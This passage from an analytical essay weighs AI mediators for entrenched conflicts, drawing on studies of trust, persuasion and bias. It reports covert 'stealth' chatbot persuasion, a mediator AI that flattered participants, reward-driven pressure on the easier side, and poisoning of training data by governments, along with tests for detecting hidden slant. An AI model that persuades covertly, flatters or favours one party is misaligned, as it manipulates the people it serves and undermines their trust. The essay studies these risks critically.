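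However, recipients often don't suspect AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans messages such as a thank-you note and a job application. Participants who knew that AI had written a message thought much less of the sender. Those who didn't know who had written it thought as well of the sender as those who believed a human had written it. Molnar reports in The Conversation that experiments with more than 1,300 people, using messages that included an emailed apology, showed the same pattern.

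A government might therefore want to hide an AI's part in its apology, but if that leaked, the other side could dismiss the apology as insincere. These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a national leader. Leaders have long used speechwriters, and Adenauer's statement helped even though officials had negotiated the text. It was politically risky because he said it in front of his own parliament. A leader could reasonably let an AI mediator point out phrases that would offend the other side, and then write the apology with advisers.

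AI may be more useful for finding arguments that fit the other side's values. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) summarises research finding that people rarely do this unprompted, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. Machines can do it on request. For *The Moral Debater* (2022), researchers generated arguments that appealed to different moral concerns and had liberals and conservatives rank them by how effective they seemed. But these rankings don't show whether the arguments would persuade people to accept a settlement.

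### Words that each side reads differently

Ambiguous wording can get an agreement signed but cause a dispute later. In the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, Northern Ireland's parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Many unionists took this to mean that Sinn Féin, the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could not stay in government unless the IRA disarmed. Sinn Féin thought it had promised only to try. The new government took office in December 1999, and Britain suspended it about ten weeks later. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. Still, the killing had largely stopped, and without the vague clause there might have been no agreement.

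The PLO's recognition of Israel was also ambiguous. Yasser Arafat led both the PLO, which recognised Israel, and Fatah, its largest faction, whose constitution still called for Israel's eradication. This let Palestinians who still held the old aim stay loyal to him, but it also kept Israeli governments from being entirely convinced that he had given it up. Atran and Axelrod think such a provisional arrangement may become permanent, and several senior Israelis told them that Arafat's successor, Mahmoud Abbas, was sincere.

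Whether vague wording works probably depends on what it is vague about. Two sides can live for decades with different ideas of whether a truce is permanent or who really owns a hill, as long as they agree on who patrols it. That doesn't work for a clause that requires one of them to hand over its weapons by a certain date. Ayalon's conditions for a *hudna* fit this pattern, since they were strict about military preparations and left recognition open.

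An AI mediator could check whether both sides understand a draft the same way by asking each privately what the text would require in a few hundred situations. If one side thought it could keep its rockets in storage and the other expected them to be destroyed, the mediator would find a disagreement that could cause a crisis before anyone signed. It would then have to decide whether to tell them or let one side sign something it had misunderstood. A human mediator may prefer not to ask, which avoids that decision.

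The sides could settle this beforehand by telling the mediator to report disagreements about actions and leave disagreements about meaning alone. Each side will also have its own AI adviser, which will probably notice any phrase the other side could read differently. Vague wording would then rarely trick anyone into signing, but it could still help two leaders who know exactly how they disagree and need a text both can defend at home.

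## Whether the parties would accept an AI mediator, and whether it may try to change their minds

An AI that can draft an agreement between two hostile leaders is of no use if they refuse to deal with it. Some professional mediators doubt that a machine could earn the leaders' trust, however capable it became.

### What mediators think a machine would lack

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, most of whom handle divorces, workplace quarrels and business disputes. They put much of their effort into winning trust, including in how they arrange the room. People also often argue about something other than what is upsetting them. One mediator, Caleb, gave the example of someone who demands a lower room temperature but is really grieving for an uncle who died of pneumonia. Another, Lina, thought AI could replace judges, who sift evidence and decide who is right, but not mediators.

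Human mediators miss things too. Ivy, a third mediator, thought a session with a married couple had gone well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not continue. She found out only because he was willing to tell her, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that people would trust an AI with such a disclosure.

In *Comparing a Human Mediator with a Mediationbot in Discernment* (2026), Mary Rowe of the MIT Sloan School of Management makes a related case about people who do not yet know what they want. She describes an employee who claims not to care about a job title but keeps returning to it. A good mediator notices, gently suggests that something else may be wrong, and drops the idea if the employee objects. People also hide interests that embarrass them, such as status or fear, and may hide them more carefully from a bot that their employer controls.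 A bot also tends to press for clear answers when someone is torn between leaving a job and staying.

Baron and Leshner found that many people who refuse a trade have never weighed it, so this matters for sacred values. But the comparison contains no measurements, and an AI wrote it with Rowe's help. A system that can describe this kind of listening so well may also be able to do some of it.

A mediator's standing is separate from whether the parties trust it. When George Mitchell, a former American senator, chaired the talks in Northern Ireland, a party leader who walked out had to consider how Washington would react. Walking out on an AI mediator would offend no one. The United Nations or a government could give an AI standing by appointing it, but the parties would then be deferring to the appointing body.

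Dialogue Action argues that it rarely helps to give enemies an optimal solution worked out by someone else, because they gain more from developing one together. Something similar happened on a small scale in one of Lina's cases, when an AI suggested a settlement figure. The parties fixed on the number and the talks stalled. An AI mediator could avoid this by asking questions and holding back its proposals, but Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions.

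### Whether people would confide in one

One argument for an AI mediator is that it could hold substantive conversations with every party at once before the first session. Human mediators often skip this step. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped these conversations in civil cases and 61% in family cases. Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* adds that AI tools could make mediators more consistent and impartial. This might matter most to weaker parties, because according to *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, a growing body of evidence suggests that the informality of human mediation can put them at a disadvantage.

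People may also feel less embarrassed with a machine than with a person. *Why AI May Be Your Best Negotiation and Mediation Coach*, a University of Missouri law article, recommends AI when asking a person for help would feel risky or awkward, but advises against using it as the mediator. In the Columbia experiment, weak players confided more in a computer, whose rules they had read, than in a human mediator.

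In March 2026, a speaker on a panel at UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, pointed out that no study had compared AI with a trained professional mediator. Bergen and Kraus have since made that comparison for the preparatory stage. They asked 38 students to imagine a quarrel with two roommates over chores, noise and guests. Either an AI system built on GPT-4o or a professional mediator then spent about ten minutes helping each student prepare for the negotiation.

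| | AI | Professional mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator, before and after (1 to 5) | 2.80 / 3.47 | 3.09 / 3.73 |
| Average error in inferring what the student wanted | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Messages that affirmed the student's view | 36.6% | 18.9% |
| Change in how important the disputed issues seemed | +0.20 | −0.36 |

Trust rose about equally, and the AI was better at working out what the students wanted, which counts against Rowe. But the students were only pretending to have roommates, so they had little to be ashamed of. The results in the last two rows are more worrying. The AI agreed with the students too readily, and they came away caring slightly more about the disputed issues, while those who had talked to a professional cared less. These figures are rough because there were so few participants. If the pattern is real, a flattering AI could make a settlement harder to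 reach by privately assuring each side for months that its grievance was justified. After Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8% in a second study.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about an AI tool that settles a dispute between a tenant and a landlord without a human judge. On average, respondents agreed slightly that the benefits outweighed the risks (3.28 out of 5). They worried most about errors, and then about the missing human element. Respondents who thought AI was fair were more favourable, but those who distrusted the courts were no more favourable than others. However, the scenario resembles a court case more than a mediation.

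*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) describes an online experiment on court-connected mediation with 1,000 people. Participants were sceptical at first, but less so after going through the process and seeing a proposed settlement. They often judged AI-written proposals fairer than human ones, but were no more willing to accept them. In *Using AI in My Disputes?*, Choi found that potential clients were more comfortable with mediators who used AI to prepare than with those who used it during sessions.

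None of these people had an enemy, and even a militia commander who likes the chatbot will worry about who can read the transcript. Still, the evidence gives no reason to think people will refuse to talk to an AI mediator just because it is a machine.

### How persuasive AI has become

If parties do confide in an AI mediator, it will have many hours to influence them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how strong that influence could be in 18,978 text conversations. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations with the AI moved them about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although the researchers had paid them to prepare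 and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but this raised their effect only to 9.7 points. The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People could barely tell whether the claims were accurate, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

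The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A peace agreement has to last much longer, and a leader whom an AI had talked into signing might soon return to his old view and be bound by terms he no longer supported.

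Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people without their knowing. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued for eight weeks against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A single open conversation, in which a chatbot challenged people's view directly, moved it by 21 points.

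The covert attempt failed partly because openings were rare. Four in ten of the people meant to receive the arguments never did. An AI mediator would not have this problem, since the parties come to discuss the subject on which it might try to influence them. In a smaller test that is closer to mediation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which sometimes had secret instructions to present it favourably. The slant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. A mediator with a hidden slant could therefore influence opinion more than the headline result suggests.

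Covert persuasion would also risk discovery. Users of the chatbot that argued covertly were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company can recover from losing some customers, but a mediator caught doing this once would probably lose both parties.

### Why moral absolutists might not move

Neither study classified people by whether they held the value at stake sacred, so the averages could hide absolutists, as the rankings of peace packages could. If 46% of an audience were absolutists, as among the settlers whom Ginges and colleagues questioned, and they did not move while everyone else moved by 24 points, the average shift would still be 13 points.

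Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI won over 48% of those who had opposed the policy, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders. But people can oppose a policy and still consider it open to discussion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises research linking moral conviction to intolerance of opposing views and resistance to majority opinion.

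The AI's way of persuading may also work poorly on absolutists. It supplies many facts, but people who refuse a trade whatever the benefits have already said that such facts don't matter to them. A long list of reasons to give up a holy city might offend them as much as a larger sum of money did.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points the other way. It reports two studies of language models that researchers had built on either deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the results, or utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their results. It finds that such models can shift people's moral leanings. Someone who moved from deontological to utilitarian views would be readier to trade sacred values in general. But changing how a person answers a moral dilemma is easier than weakening their attachment to the land where their family died.

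### When persuasion stops being mediation

Mediators already influence people, and they disagree about how far they should go. Stephen, a mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, had a case in which a husband wanted to leave his wife on the street. He kept trying to influence the husband until the couple reached a fair agreement. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thinks that pushing people to agree oversteps her role, but she would like an AI to tell clients their real chances in court, which she feels unable to do herself.

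Giving a client those odds corrects a belief without changing the client's aims. Asking a religious leader whether his faith forbids a 30-year truce, or only a permanent surrender, helps him apply his own value. But a mediator that argues the land is not holy is trying to change what he wants, when he came for help in getting it.

His approval afterwards would not justify this, because he would be judging the change by his new values. The mediator therefore needs his specific consent beforehand, since agreeing to mediation is not agreeing to a debate about one's religion. One useful test is whether the method would still work if the mediator announced it. An open argument would pass, but the slanted discussion of social media probably would not. A negotiator can consent only for himself. If he comes home with new convictions, he no longer represents the people who sent him, and they may reject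 whatever he signed.

A mediator that tries to persuade the parties may lose its neutrality, even if it does so openly. Suppose A and B each insist on 60% of a valley. A mediator could persuade each to give up 10 percentage points, or persuade B alone to give up 20. An AI rewarded for agreements has no reason to prefer the even split, and will press whichever side is easier to move. Garcia Ayala and colleagues similarly argue that a company that charges per agreement may build an agent that favours the parties best placed to decide quickly.

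A non-negotiable value may also be worth keeping. In December 1860, Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky tried to prevent the American Civil War by proposing constitutional amendments that would have permanently protected slavery in the South and in the territories south of a set line. Republicans would not let slavery spread, and the plan failed. A mediator that persuaded them to compromise might have prevented or delayed the war and left nearly four million people enslaved. A mediator that treats every absolute refusal as an obstacle will try hardest to change the minds of the people with the strongest principles, whether or not they are right.

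One argument for letting a mediator challenge sacred claims is that some rest on falsehoods, and leaving those unchallenged keeps people under the influence of whoever spread them. Preachers, party leaders and advertisers try to change people's values all the time, but they do not claim to serve both sides of a dispute. A party that wants its convictions tested can ask its own AI adviser, which has no obligation to the other side. That seems a better place for such arguments than the mediator's private sessions.

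If the parties do want the mediator to argue with them, they could limit how it does so. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment suggests capping the length and speed of its messages, which is easy to check. In that experiment, an AI under such a cap was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but no more so. The parties could also require the mediator to show each side's advisers every argument it had used on that side.

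### Conflicts that people may want to keep

Some political theorists object to making agreement the goal. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between opposed values is a permanent part of democratic politics, and that a supposed consensus usually obscures who lost. She thinks politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for incompatible aims but accept each other's right to do so.

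Critics have made related arguments against the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the theorist Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such systems take the politics out of public decisions by treating them as technical problems.

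*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which discusses the Habermas Machine, cites Mouffe and offers a partial answer. An AI could report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, so that the participants know exactly what is in dispute, and leave the disagreement to a vote or a negotiation.

Letting the parties remain adversaries works where they share a parliament or a court in which to continue their dispute. Two states at war do not, so telling them to remain adversaries is little help. But a settlement can create such a forum. Under the Good Friday Agreement, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom until a majority there votes to join a united Ireland. Unionists and nationalists kept their incompatible aims and accepted a rule for deciding between them. Peace did not require a mediator to talk either side out of its aim, which would have been harder.

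### Whose values, and whose machine

Even an AI mediator that never argues for a position has to decide which requests sound reasonable, and its training shapes that judgment. IFIT's *Values in Conflict* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to have good values, although many cultures hold values that are different rather than better or worse. One culture may value formality and another warmth. IFIT proposes scoring models on whether they can make a strong case for both sides when such values conflict, and whether they can explain how their answers would change under another culture's assumptions.

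IFIT also suggests that chatbots should by default follow the main values of the user's own culture. That might suit an adviser, but it cannot guide a mediator whose two users come from different cultures. Treating both sides' values as equally legitimate also has limits, because IFIT asks for this only between reasonable values, and in a bitter conflict each side may deny that the other's values are reasonable.

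Suppose A's closest ally built the mediator. Kydd showed that a mediator's sympathy for A can make its warnings to A more believable, but B gains nothing from that when the mediator is asking B to reconsider something sacred. The bias need not be deliberate. The model might describe A's claim as a security need and B's as a historical grievance, and B's negotiators might feel the difference without being able to prove it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even where both sides have equal access to the best AI, power could pass to the company that decides which positions it will argue for. Slides on online dispute resolution from Santa Clara Law (2026) include the more general warning that it is easy to build an online kangaroo court.

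Testing would catch some of this. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by giving the chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and watching for changes in its answers. The parties could give a mediator invented disputes, then swap the two countries' names and check whether the terms it proposes for each country swap too. This would detect favouritism towards a country, but not a preference for the kind of argument that one country tends to make.

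Dialogue Action suggests putting the same question to several models trained on different sources, perhaps including one trained only on religious texts, and letting the parties examine the answers together. Even if a model's builder is neutral, its sources may be corrupt, since a government can publish thousands of fake posts to influence models that learn from them.

Two states might do better to choose one AI mediator each than to look for a single neutral one. They could then put forward only the proposals that both systems endorsed. International arbitration has a similar arrangement, in which each side commonly appoints one arbitrator and the two appointees choose a third. The states would probably see fewer proposals, but neither would have to trust a system built by its enemy's allies.
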